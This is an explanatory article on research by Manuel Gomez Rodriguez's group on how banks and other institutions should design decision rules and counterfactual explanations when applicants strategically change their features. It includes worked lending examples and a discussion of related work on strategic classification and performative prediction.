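# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez on strategic behavior in response to algorithmic decisions

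## What changes when people adapt to a decision rule?

Banks, employers and universities often use statistical models to help decide whom to accept. These models estimate, for example, whether a borrower would repay a loan or a student would finish a degree. Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Kaiserslautern, Germany, studies how institutions should make these decisions when applicants know the rule and change themselves to satisfy it. The question draws on both machine learning and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

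In the lecture *Human-Centric Machine Learning*, on the use of machine learning in high-stakes decisions, Gomez Rodriguez lists the neglect of strategic behavior among the main faults of traditional models. Developers mostly designed those models to learn from a fixed body of data, but applicants change their behavior in response to decision rules. Growing pressure on institutions to disclose their rules makes this easier, since anyone can work out what to change once a bank publishes its criteria. The European Research Council funded this line of work. One aim, according to the project report *Human-Centric Machine Learning* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, is to steer applicants' efforts toward changes that make the decisions more useful and fairer.

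Gomez Rodriguez's group develops its main ideas on this question in two papers. In *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2024) consider an institution that publishes its whole rule. The group first posted this paper in 2019, and it was later published in the journal *Management Science*. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) consider an institution that keeps its rule private and tells each rejected person only what to change. Stratis Tsirtsis gives the fullest account of both models, along with later experiments, in his doctoral thesis, *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), which Gomez Rodriguez supervised. According to the thesis, Behzad Tabibian and Moein Khajehnejad contributed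 to the early model and some of the first theorems, and Tsirtsis did the rest of the theory and the experiments.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists had already studied people who alter their features, the facts an institution uses to judge them, under the name strategic classification. They mostly treated these people as a threat. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. An admissions office could make good use of the number of books until parents heard about it and bought books that nobody reads, which would leave their children no better prepared. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, and connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it.

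One model of the problem is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a program that sorts people into "accept" and "reject". Contestant sees the classifier and may then change their features at a cost. Jury scores when the classifier's decision on the changed features matches the correct decision for the original ones. Because the correct decision depends only on the original features, changing them can mislead the classifier but can never make a person more deserving.

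Jury's natural defense is to require more books than really matter, so that only families who start above the true threshold find it worthwhile to buy the rest. For a broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best accuracy achievable in the game. But deserving families then have to buy useless books too. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) note that such defensive classifiers can be too conservative and harm society.

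Gomez Rodriguez's group departs from this approach by optimizing decisions rather than the accuracy of predictions. A bank may predict that an applicant will repay with probability 0.7, but it still has to decide whether to lend. Accuracy matters to the bank only as a means of getting loans repaid at a tolerable cost, so the group looks for the decision rule that earns the most after everyone has reacted to it.

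The group also drops the assumption that people who adapt to a decision rule are trying to deceive the decision maker. In one of Gomez Rodriguez's examples, an insurer reveals that it bases premiums on speeding tickets. Drivers may then slow down to pay less, and slower drivers are probably less risky to insure. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez imagine a bank that promises a customer a loan if she cuts her credit card debt by 20%. She then pays less interest, and her finances are sounder when the loan falls due. Tsirtsis adds the example of a law firm that hires applicants based on how many internships they have done. Applicants who do more internships learn something about the job. By contrast, if a software company publishes its recruitment exercises, applicants practice only those, and the company hires people who are good at the exercises but not necessarily at the job.

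Improvement is a change of features that also raises a person's real chance of a good outcome, and gaming is a change that does not. Miller and colleagues made the distinction exact by comparing the average true outcome before and after people respond to a rule. If the average rises, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Working out which is the case requires knowledge of causes, which data on applicants may not supply. For example, an employer who rewards contributions to open-source software could see the same correlation between contributions and skill whether contributing makes people better programmers or good programmers simply tend to contribute more. The reward raises skill only in the first case.

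Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only a symptom of the outcome and none of its causes, provided that the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. The speeding tickets are arguably an example. Gomez Rodriguez labels them a causal feature, but a ticket records how somebody drove, and the incentive works because driving carefully is the easiest way to avoid getting one.

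### The model

In the model used in the 2024 paper and the thesis, each applicant has a feature value x, which is one possible combination of the facts the bank uses. The bank sorts continuous facts such as income into ranges, so there is a finite number m of feature values. With d facts and n levels for each, m equals n to the power d. Tsirtsis assumes that d is small, partly because lenders often rely on a few summary figures such as a credit score, and partly so that a person can review the resulting rule before using it. P(x) is the share of the population that starts at x.

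The outcome probability, P(y=1|x), is the chance that a person with features x has a successful outcome if the bank accepts them. The bank's policy, π(x), is the probability that it accepts a person with those features. It can be 0, 1, or anything in between, in which case the bank decides at random with that probability. γ (gamma) is the cost of one acceptance, measured in successful outcomes. If γ is 0.1, making ten loans costs the bank as much as one repaid loan brings in. Accepting a person with features x therefore earns the bank P(y=1|x) − γ on average.

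If nobody reacted to the policy, the bank's total would be a sum with a separate term for each feature value, and the bank would accept people wherever that term is positive. This amounts to a threshold rule that accepts everyone whose outcome probability is at least γ. The only difficulty would be estimating the probabilities.

But people can change from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′) measured in the same units as the chance of acceptance. A person benefits from a change that costs 0.3 only if it raises that chance by more than 0.3, and never benefits from one that costs more than 1. The bank commits to its policy first and people respond to it, which economists call a Stackelberg game. Tsirtsis illustrates it with two friends who would each rather attend a concert together than alone but disagree about the composer. Whoever goes to the hall first and then invites the other gets to hear the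 composer they prefer. The bank has the same advantage, because it can choose its policy based on how it expects people to respond.

A person's best response is the feature value x′ with the largest π(x′) − c(x, x′), and staying put is one of the options. When two values tie, Tsirtsis assumes that the person picks the one with the higher outcome probability. Adding up the shares of everyone whose best response is x′ gives the induced distribution, P(x′; π), which describes how people are spread over the feature values after they have responded. The bank's utility is its average profit over this new population:

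u(π) = Σ P(x′; π) · π(x′) · (P(y=1|x′) − γ), summed over all feature values x′.

The policy now determines both whom the bank accepts at each feature value and how many people have that value. Changing the policy at one value can leave no one at another, so the bank can no longer consider each term separately.

The model assumes, as is common in this kind of work, that people know the policy and respond to it rationally, and that the bank knows what each change would cost them. Its most important assumption is that P(y=1|x) stays fixed when people change their features, so every upward move is a real improvement. Someone who goes from a feature value with outcome probability 0.4 to one with 0.7 becomes a person who repays with probability 0.7, just like those who were already there.

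Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez say that they hold the probabilities fixed for simplicity, and that the probabilities may shift if unobserved features explain part of the outcome. This is a large simplification. Miller and colleagues prove that any method for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem, and holding the probabilities fixed amounts to assuming that problem is solved, with an answer that suits the bank. The thesis relaxes the assumption in experiments, where the bank's advantage shrinks as gaming makes up more of the effort.

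### A case with three feature values

A small example from the thesis, with three feature values and γ = 0.1, shows how much the reaction can matter. The values could stand for applicants with no credit card debt, some debt and heavy debt, though Tsirtsis gives only the numbers.

| Feature value | Share of applicants | Outcome probability | Profit per acceptance | Cost of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
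| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | none possible |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 to value 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 to value 2, 1.2 to value 1 |

Moving down is free. Jumping directly from 3 to 1 costs twice as much as the two single steps combined, but people respond only once, so they can't take the two steps separately.

Under the plain threshold rule, the bank accepts everyone because every outcome probability is above 0.1. Nobody has a reason to change, so the population stays the same. The utility is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.48. Out of 100 applicants, 58 repay, and lending to all 100 costs the bank the equivalent of 10 repaid loans.

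Now suppose the bank accepts only values 1 and 2. People at value 3 would get nothing by staying. Moving to value 2 guarantees acceptance at a cost of 0.3, for a net benefit of 0.7, so they all move and the bank rejects nobody. People at value 2 are already sure of acceptance and stay. That leaves 0.1 of the population at value 1 and 0.9 at value 2, and the utility is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63.

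A stricter rule does worse. If the bank accepts only value 1, people at value 2 move up at a cost of 0.3, while people at value 3 stay where they are because moving would cost them 1.2 for a benefit of 1. Half the population ends at value 1 and the bank rejects the other half, for a utility of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The bank would like both groups to move up one step. No rule that accepts or rejects each value with certainty can achieve that here, because value 2 would have to be attractive enough to draw people from value 3 and unattractive enough to make those already at value 2 move to value 1.

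Accepting some people by lottery can give a higher utility than a plain threshold rule. Tsirtsis finds by brute-force search that the best policy always accepts value 1, accepts value 2 with probability 0.7 and never accepts value 3. A person at value 2 gets 0.7 by staying and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by moving to value 1, and under the tie rule they move. A person at value 3 gets 0 by staying, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by moving to value 2 and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 by moving to value 1, so they move to value 2. Half the population is then at value 1 and half at value 2. The utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66, more than a third above that of the plain threshold rule.

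Utility falls sharply if the acceptance probability is set just above the optimum. If the bank accepts value 2 with probability 0.71 instead of 0.7, the people there no longer gain by moving up. They stay, the people from value 3 join them, and the utility drops to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.47, which is slightly worse than accepting everyone. An error in the other direction does little harm. At 0.69 the utility is still about 0.657, and nobody's choice depends on how a tie breaks. A bank unsure of its applicants' costs would therefore do better to set the probability a little low. Such jumps may also help explain why the best policy is hard to find when there are more than a handful of feature values.

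## How can a decision maker find the best policy?

A bank can look for the best policy by repeated adjustment, but in the Gomez Rodriguez group's model, this method can leave it with the plain threshold rule forever. The bank publishes a policy, waits for applicants to respond, and works out the best policy for the applicants it now has. It then publishes that policy and repeats the process until nothing changes. Institutions already do something similar when they retrain their models on recent data.

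### Why retraining fails

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their framework, each model θ induces its own distribution of people and outcomes, D(θ), and a loss function measures how badly a model does on each case. They define two kinds of solution:

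- A stable point is a model that has the lowest loss on the data it induces. A bank that retrains on those data gets the same model back.
- An optimum is a model with the lowest loss when the bank judges every candidate θ on that candidate's own data, D(θ).

In the earlier case with three feature values, retraining can leave the bank with a utility of 0.48, although 0.66 is possible. Suppose the bank starts by accepting everyone. Nobody changes their features, so the bank sees the same population as before. Everyone in it is worth accepting, so retraining returns the same policy.

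The same thing happens with any numbers. When the bank takes its applicants as given, the plain threshold rule is best for every distribution of applicants, because the outcome probabilities at each feature value stay the same when people move. One round of retraining therefore brings the bank to that rule from any starting point, except at feature values where nobody remains, and there its choice makes no difference.

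That exception is why the policy that accepts only values 1 and 2, with a utility of 0.63, counts as stable. Everyone who starts at value 3 moves up, so the bank loses nothing by rejecting value 3. But if even one applicant stayed there, the bank would expect to earn 0.3 by accepting them. If it changed its policy to accept value 3, everyone who starts there would stay there in the next round, and the utility would fall to 0.48.

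The optimum is not stable. It accepts people at value 2 with probability 0.7, so the bank turns away 30% of them, even though each would earn it 0.6 on average. With the population held fixed, accepting all of them would raise the utility from 0.66 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. But if the bank announced this policy, people who start at value 2 would no longer move up to value 1, and the utility would be 0.63 at most. The bank can earn 0.66 only if it commits to the lottery.

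Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, explain the difference using game theory. An optimum is the equilibrium of a Stackelberg game like the bank's. A stable point corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other is already doing. They also prove that when people respond strongly enough to changes in the model, computing a stable point is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

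Lenders also have incomplete data, because they learn whether people repay only if they lend to them. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) construct an example in which everybody would repay, but the bank lends only to a group making up 10% of applicants. Retraining on the accepted applicants then pushes the model as far as possible from the one complete data would give, even though nobody reacts to the policy. They propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants, within known limits, and prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable point. In the three-value case, though, even complete data would leave a bank at 0.48 if it began by accepting everyone.

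### Is this a case of performative prediction?

Tsirtsis sees performative prediction as a related but separate field with different aims. He argues that it focuses on predictive accuracy, does not separate predictions from decisions, and rests on different technical assumptions. By contrast, Perdomo and colleagues consider every form of strategic adaptation they know of to be a special case of performative prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also treats strategic classification as formally a special case.

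The wider view seems right as a matter of definition. If we treat the policy as the model and the negative of the bank's profit as the loss, the bank's best policy is an optimum as Perdomo and colleagues define it. Their definition doesn't require the loss to measure accuracy.

But Tsirtsis is right that the technical assumptions differ, and this matters more in practice. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss function has enough curvature and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the population, retraining converges to a stable point and stable points lie close to optima. Neither condition holds here. For a fixed population, the bank's utility is linear in the acceptance probabilities, so it has no curvature. And raising the acceptance probability at value 2 from 0.7 to 0.71 changes the behavior of 40% of the population. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*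 (2025) identifies the main distinction as that performative prediction assumes people's responses vary smoothly, while the other models it covers start from what people want. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) points out that without conditions like Perdomo's, stable points can be drastically worse than optima.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

The bank therefore has to search for the optimum directly. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in polynomial time (in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of m, the number of feature values) would also give polynomial-time solutions to many other problems for which none is known.

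Their proof turns a logic puzzle called SAT into a lending problem. In a SAT puzzle, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause, such as "A is true or B is false", is satisfied. For each variable, Tsirtsis and colleagues create two feature values, one for "true" and one for "false". They set the costs and profits so that the bank earns most by accepting exactly one of the two. It then earns about 5 units, compared with 4 for accepting neither and 3 for accepting both. The best policy therefore assigns true or false to every variable.

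They then add a small group of applicants for each clause. These applicants can move only to feature values that make their clause true, so the bank profits from them only if it accepts at least one of those values. The most profitable policy therefore satisfies every clause whenever that is possible, so a fast way to find it would also solve SAT quickly.

Threshold rules therefore can't always be best, unless all these hard problems turn out to be easy, because there are only about m different cutoffs and a bank could quickly try each one. But the proof uses contrived costs, with some moves free and others impossible. More orderly costs narrow the search considerably.

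### When costs add up

One feature value is better than another if it has a higher outcome probability. Tsirtsis proves that if better values take more effort to reach, and moving to a worse value takes none, then at least one optimal policy never gives a better value a lower acceptance probability than a worse one.

Suppose also that costs add up, so that moving two steps at once costs the same as the two steps separately. Some optimal policy then has an even simpler form. It always accepts the best feature value. At every later value with an outcome probability above γ, it either repeats the previous acceptance probability or lowers it by exactly the cost of the step:

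π(xᵢ) = π(xᵢ₋₁) or π(xᵢ) = max(0, π(xᵢ₋₁) − c(xᵢ, xᵢ₋₁)).

Roughly, this is because a smaller reduction wouldn't lead anyone to take the step, so the bank would only turn away profitable applicants. A larger one is unnecessary because people already take the step when the reduction equals the cost.

Costs don't add up in the original three-value case, because the direct jump from value 3 to value 1 is too expensive. If it cost 0.6, the same as two single steps, the bank would need to compare only four policies:

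| Acceptance probability at values 1, 2, 3 | Who moves | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | nobody | 0.48 |
| 1, 1, 0.7 | value 3 to value 2 | 0.63 |
| 1, 0.7, 0.7 | value 2 to value 1 | 0.555 |
| 1, 0.7, 0.4 | values 2 and 3 to value 1 | 0.90 |

Under the last policy, everyone moves to value 1 and the bank accepts them all. Accepting only value 1 would have the same effect. The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy has the special form, but there may be others.

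Each additional feature value doubles the number of candidates, so 20 values give more than half a million. Tsirtsis and colleagues avoid listing them all by using dynamic programming, a technique that solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the results. This works because people's responses are easy to predict under a policy of this form. People whose outcome probability is above γ move up until they reach a value where the acceptance probability is the same as at the previous value, or one where acceptance is certain. Tsirtsis calls the values where people stop "blocking".

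The algorithm starts near the bottom of the list and works upward. For each feature value and each possible blocking value above it, it stores the best continuation it has found for the rest of the list. To choose between blocking and stepping down at a new value, it only has to compare stored results. Sometimes it must lower the probabilities in a stored continuation to fit those above it. If any would become negative, it blocks at those values and may have to solve part of the problem again in another round. With m feature values, each round takes on the order of m³ steps and there are at most about m rounds, so the total is O(m⁴). Doubling the number of feature values multiplies the worst-case running time by about 16.

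The algorithm doesn't always find the optimum, since the best continuation before the lowering may not be the best one afterward. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 version of their paper that they have no guarantee of how close it comes. Tsirtsis conjectures that even this orderly version of the problem is NP-hard, but leaves the proof as an open problem. He compares it to the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag, except that here each item's value depends on what else is in the bag.

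### When costs follow no pattern

With arbitrary costs, the best policy can treat the applicants least likely to repay better than those in the middle. Tsirtsis changes the three-value case so that any move up from value 3, the group least likely to repay, costs more than 1 and moving down is no longer free. The best policies now always accept people at values 1 and 3 but accept those at value 2 with a probability of at most 0.7. People at value 3 won't move whatever the bank does, so it might as well accept them. People at value 2 can be persuaded to move up, so the bank makes staying there less attractive.

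For such costs, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a search that changes one acceptance probability at a time. It starts with a policy that rejects everyone, then goes through the feature values, usually from best to worst, and sets each probability to whatever gives the highest utility while the others stay fixed. At each feature value, it has to try only the m or so probabilities at which somebody's best response might change. The search stops when a full pass brings no improvement.

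In the original three-value case, the search first accepts value 1 with certainty, which gives a utility of 0.45. It then sets the probability of accepting value 2 to 0.7, which raises the utility to 0.66. No change at value 3 raises it further, so the search has found the optimum in a single pass.

In general, however, the search guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no change at a single feature value can improve. The same case has a worse local optimum, with acceptance probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.7 and a utility of 0.63. To raise its utility to 0.66 from there, the bank would have to lower the probabilities at values 2 and 3 together.

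It is also unclear how long the search can take. In the 2020 version, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as polynomial, but in the thesis, Tsirtsis claims only that it ends after a finite number of steps, each of which sets one probability. Both versions give an upper limit of m^(1+1/ū) − 1 steps, where ū is the largest number that divides 1 and all the differences between costs exactly. In the three-value case, ū is 0.1, so the exponent is 11 and the limit is 177,146 steps, although the search takes only six, including a second pass to confirm the result. With costs measured to two decimal places, the exponent could be as high as 101. The limit is therefore polynomial only if the costs never become more finely graded, which makes the thesis's weaker claim safer.

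Anagnostides and colleagues study strategic classification in its original form, where the aim is accuracy. They prove that finding a solution that no change to a single label can improve is PLS-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as a whole class of local search problems with no known fast solution. Their theorem doesn't cover the bank's utility, but it makes it less likely that searching one value at a time is always fast.

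### How well the algorithms perform

Tsirtsis tested both algorithms on artificial populations. He drew outcome probabilities at random between 0 and 1, set γ to 0.3 and repeated each experiment 100 times. He compared the algorithms with the plain threshold rule, the threshold rule that performs best when people respond to it, and the optimal policy, which he found by brute force.

When costs were additive, the dynamic program came very close to the optimum and consistently beat the one-at-a-time search. It was much faster and rarely needed more than two rounds. But brute force soon became too slow as the number of feature values grew, so this evidence comes from small problems. With random costs, where the dynamic program doesn't apply, the one-at-a-time search and the best threshold rule performed best. A bank facing costs like these might do nearly as well by trying every cutoff.

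Tsirtsis also tested the one-at-a-time search on a public dataset of credit card holders and their payments. He sorted people into groups with similar finances and combined these groups with features that people can't change, such as age group. With these simplified features, the best classifier predicted payment correctly 80.49% of the time, compared with 80.59% using the original features. He set γ to the median outcome probability, so the plain threshold rule would accept half of the people if nobody reacted.

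This experiment uses data on real people and payments, but simulates the reactions. Tsirtsis set the cost of a change at α times the largest shift it requires in a person's percentile rank on any one feature. When α is 10, nobody gains by moving more than 10 percentile points. When α is 1, even the largest possible shift costs no more than 1. He ruled out some changes, such as erasing a history of overdue payments.

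The search achieved a higher utility than both threshold rules, and utility rose as changes became easier. According to a sentence in both the 2020 version and the thesis, more people move toward the best feature values as changing becomes harder, but this appears to be reversed. In another of Tsirtsis's illustrations, the best policy accepts only a few of the best feature values when changes are easy, which encourages people to move to them.

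The advantage over the best threshold rule was greatest when the cost of changing was high. The three-value case suggests why. If moving from value 3 to value 1 costs only 0.6, the bank can get everyone to move to value 1 by accepting only people there, and no policy does better than this threshold rule. If the move costs 1.2, people at value 3 won't attempt it, and the bank needs a lottery at value 2 to get people at values 2 and 3 to move.

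## What if people are told only what to change, and not the whole policy?

Many banks would refuse to publish their whole policy. In the model by Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, rejected applicants instead receive counterfactual explanations of which features to change, and by how much, to be accepted. Online car insurance simulators already let customers enter their details and learn whether they qualify for a deal. The simulators could also show customers who don't qualify what would make them eligible.

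This secrecy is mainly meant to protect trade secrets. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also appeal to the law, writing that the European Union already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The law was less settled than that. In a 2017 article they cite, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains no such right. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), Vo, Chau and colleagues refer more cautiously to provisions commonly called a right to explanation.

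In the 2020 model, the bank chooses a set of at most k explanations, each a feature value that it promises to accept with certainty. Without the limit, somebody could pose as many different applicants and piece together the policy from the answers. Each rejected person receives one explanation and knows nothing else about the policy or what the bank tells other people. They move to the suggested value if doing so raises their chance of acceptance by at least the cost of moving. Someone who currently has no chance of acceptance will therefore make the suggested change if it costs 1 or less.

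If a person is willing to follow several of the explanations, the bank gives them the one with the highest outcome probability, even if another would take less effort. As in the earlier model, every such change is a real improvement.

### Choosing the explanations

Suppose first that the bank keeps its existing policy and chooses only the explanations. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use the Set Cover problem to prove that finding the best k explanations is NP-hard. An example of Set Cover is deciding whether a school can cover every subject by hiring k teachers, each of whom teaches only some subjects.

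This becomes a lending problem if each subject is a group of rejected applicants and each teacher is a feature value at which everybody repays. Applicants can move without effort to the value of any teacher who covers their subject, but can't move to any other value. The bank earns the maximum only if its k explanations include a value that each group can reach. A fast way to find the best explanations would therefore also solve Set Cover quickly.

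The bank can still get reasonably close, because explanations have diminishing returns. Adding an explanation to a small set raises utility by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. This property, called submodularity, holds here because a new explanation helps only with people who had no target within reach or had a worse one, and there are fewer such people as the set grows.

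Adding an explanation also never lowers utility when the policy is fixed. Given these two properties, a classic theorem guarantees that a simple greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible utility. The bank starts with no explanations and repeatedly adds whichever one raises utility most. This takes on the order of k × m² steps.

### Choosing the policy as well

Explanations affect only the people the policy rejects. In the three-value case, the plain threshold rule accepts everyone, so explanations can't raise the utility above 0.48. To do better, the bank has to change its policy too.

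For any given set of explanations, the best policy is easy to find. Changing the acceptance probability at a feature value outside the set affects only the people who start there, because nobody else knows about it. The bank can therefore decide about each value separately, which it couldn't do when it published the policy. It accepts everyone whose value is in the set. It also accepts people at any other value with an outcome probability of at least γ, unless they could reach a better value in the set at a cost of 1 or less. It rejects everyone else and never needs a lottery.

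This policy rejects some people whom the plain threshold rule would accept. The bank would profit from lending to them as they are, but it would profit more if they improved first. They would have no reason to change if the bank accepted them now, so it rejects them to give them the strongest possible reason to follow the explanation.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez don't apply this method to the three-value case, but the calculation is short:

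| Explanation | Values accepted | Who moves | Utility | Utility if the policy leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2 and 3 | nobody | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "reach value 1" | 1 and 3 | value 2 to value 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| "reach value 2" | 1 and 2 | value 3 to value 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With "reach value 1", the bank rejects people at value 2 because they can move up for 0.3. Moving up from value 3 would take 1.2, so the bank accepts people there as they are. Half the population ends up at value 1 and half at value 3, for a utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

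This works only if people at value 2 don't find out that the bank accepts value 3. Moving down is free, so if the policy leaked, they would take on more debt instead of paying it off. That would leave 0.9 of the population at value 3, and the utility would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, well below what the bank earns by accepting everyone.

"Reach value 2" is the better choice. It has the same effect as openly accepting only values 1 and 2, so it earns the same 0.63, and a leak would change nothing. Offering both explanations also earns 0.63. Adding "reach value 2" therefore gains the bank 0.15 if it has no other explanation but only 0.03 if it already offers "reach value 1", an example of diminishing returns.

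Ideally, the bank would tell people at value 2 to reach value 1 and people at value 3 to reach value 2, which would give it a utility of 0.75. But it can't promise to accept people who reach value 2 while rejecting those who start there. In this case, publishing the policy with a lottery gives the bank a utility of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for giving explanations.

Keeping the policy secret can also earn more than publishing it. Suppose people at value 3 couldn't move up at all. "Reach value 1" would still earn 0.60, but the best published policy would earn only 0.555. It would have to lower the acceptance probability to 0.7 at value 3 as well as value 2, because otherwise people at value 2 would move down.

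When the bank chooses the policy and explanations together, adding explanations still brings diminishing returns, but an extra one can now lower utility. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez give an example in which 80% of people start at a middle value. If the bank offers only the top value as an explanation, everyone moves there and the utility is 0.9. If it adds the middle value, it must accept the people already there, so they stay and the utility falls to 0.5.

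The simple greedy method therefore loses its guarantee. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use a randomized version, which ranks the remaining explanations by how much utility each would add and picks one at random from the top k. They also include dummy explanations that are too hard for anyone to follow, so the method can in effect add nothing. On average, it achieves at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible utility. This guarantee is weak, because in the three-value case a bank that accepts everyone and explains nothing already gets 76% of the best utility available with explanations. The support for the method therefore comes mostly from experiments.

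### Tests on loan and credit card data

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both methods on two public datasets. One covers about 1.27 million loans made through the American company LendingClub between 2007 and 2018. They sorted these loans into 400 feature values. The other is the credit card dataset used to test published policies, with 30,000 people and 3,200 feature values. They allowed one explanation for every 20 feature values, or 20 for the loans and 160 for the credit cards, and ran each experiment 20 times. They set γ and simulated people's responses as they did for published policies.

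They compared the two methods with three alternatives, all of which use the plain threshold rule:

- The "black box" bank gives no explanations.
- The "minimum cost" bank chooses explanations that are as cheap as possible for people to follow.
- The "diverse" bank chooses explanations so that as many people as possible have one worth following.

Both new methods consistently earned more than all three alternatives. Choosing the policy as well as the explanations helped most when changes were easy, and helped more with the credit card data than with the loan data. People can't change some of the features in the credit card data, so many of those rejected by the plain threshold rule could not reach an accepted value. Most people in this dataset did not improve with explanations alone, but a large share did when the method also chose the policy. In the loan data, where the experiment treated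 every feature as changeable, many people improved with explanations alone.

The black-box comparison probably makes explanations look somewhat more useful than they are. It assumes that people who receive no explanation do nothing, but a rejected borrower might well guess that paying off debt would help. The loan data also include only applications that LendingClub accepted, so they can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

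Another test on the loan data allowed for people sharing their explanations. With some probability, each person also saw a second explanation, chosen at random from the bank's set, and followed whichever benefited them more. Because both guaranteed acceptance, this was the one that took less effort to follow. The joint method kept a large advantage even when such leaks were common.

But in this test, only other explanations leak, and they all lead to feature values the bank wants people to reach. The test doesn't cover a leak of the policy itself, which lowers utility from 0.60 to 0.36 in the three-value case. Such a leak would only require a rejected applicant to hear that the bank had accepted someone with more debt.

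The last test concerned age. With 32 explanations for the credit card data, the greedy method favored people between 25 and 59 and did not account for the potential of those over 60 to improve. The method adds whichever explanation raises total utility most, so it favors larger groups. Because people can't change their age, explanations written for other age groups don't help someone over 60.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez corrected this with a quota for each age group. An equal split among the four groups would allow eight explanations each. The quota spread improvement more evenly across the groups. With it, the simple greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 50% of the best utility possible under the quota, down from 63% without one.

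### How much should a decision maker disclose?

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez find that transparency increases utility, and suggest that this may persuade institutions to be more open. The result is not surprising given their assumptions that everyone who follows an explanation becomes a better borrower and that the bank chooses which changes to suggest. In his thesis, Tsirtsis makes the more careful claim that transparency can raise utility if the policy encourages effort that leads to real improvement.

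Other work supports openness even when changes bring no improvement. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider an institution that hides its current rule from applicants who know its past ones, as when universities publish old admission cutoffs. Applicants who know the current rule and can't satisfy it usually don't change, but those who rely on old rules may change anyway, and many different kinds of applicant can end up looking alike. Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes in the worst case. The increase depends on how many different feature values people can disguise as the same one and on how long they remember past rules.

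Openness looks less attractive if applicants can lie. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) considers rejected people who can either follow a recommendation or falsely report the features of someone the bank would accept. People share what they learn, as applicants do when they post graduate admission results on websites such as GradCafe. Recommendations are especially useful to liars because they tend to describe someone who only just qualifies, and such a person is easy to imitate.

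Chen and colleagues ran simulations using data on law students, incomes and German borrowers. As the institution gave recommendations to more of the people it rejected, the share who followed them generally fell and the share who lied rose. An institution seeking to maximize its own utility would therefore often withhold recommendations from most people. Subsidies such as free financial education could change this by making honest improvement easier without making lying easier. But Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benefits would justify the expense.

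This is a more serious problem for the 2020 model than its own leakage test. In that test, someone who sees another person's explanation may choose an easier improvement but still improves, whereas in Chen's model they may not improve at all. The risk of explaining decisions therefore depends largely on whether the institution can check what people report. For example, it is less risky for a bank that sees an applicant's credit card balance than for one that relies on the applicant's word.

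Partial disclosure can also mislead honest people. Vo and colleagues show that some common explanations, such as a simplified version of the model, can exaggerate the benefit of a change. People may then make changes that aren't worth it to them. Counterfactual explanations avoid this because they give a specific change and its result, so people can judge whether the change is worth making. This relies on the same assumption as the 2020 model, that people either follow the recommendation or change nothing.

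The best amount of disclosure may lie between full openness and secrecy. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies institutions that announce several possible rules and privately choose one. For example, an employer might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Cautious applicants prepare only if they can manage both, which may discourage weaker candidates more than strong ones. Hikri and Rosenfeld find that the right amount of ambiguity can make decisions more accurate than if nobody adapted. However, for any given rule, adding more possible rules can only increase the effort qualified people need to make sure they are accepted.

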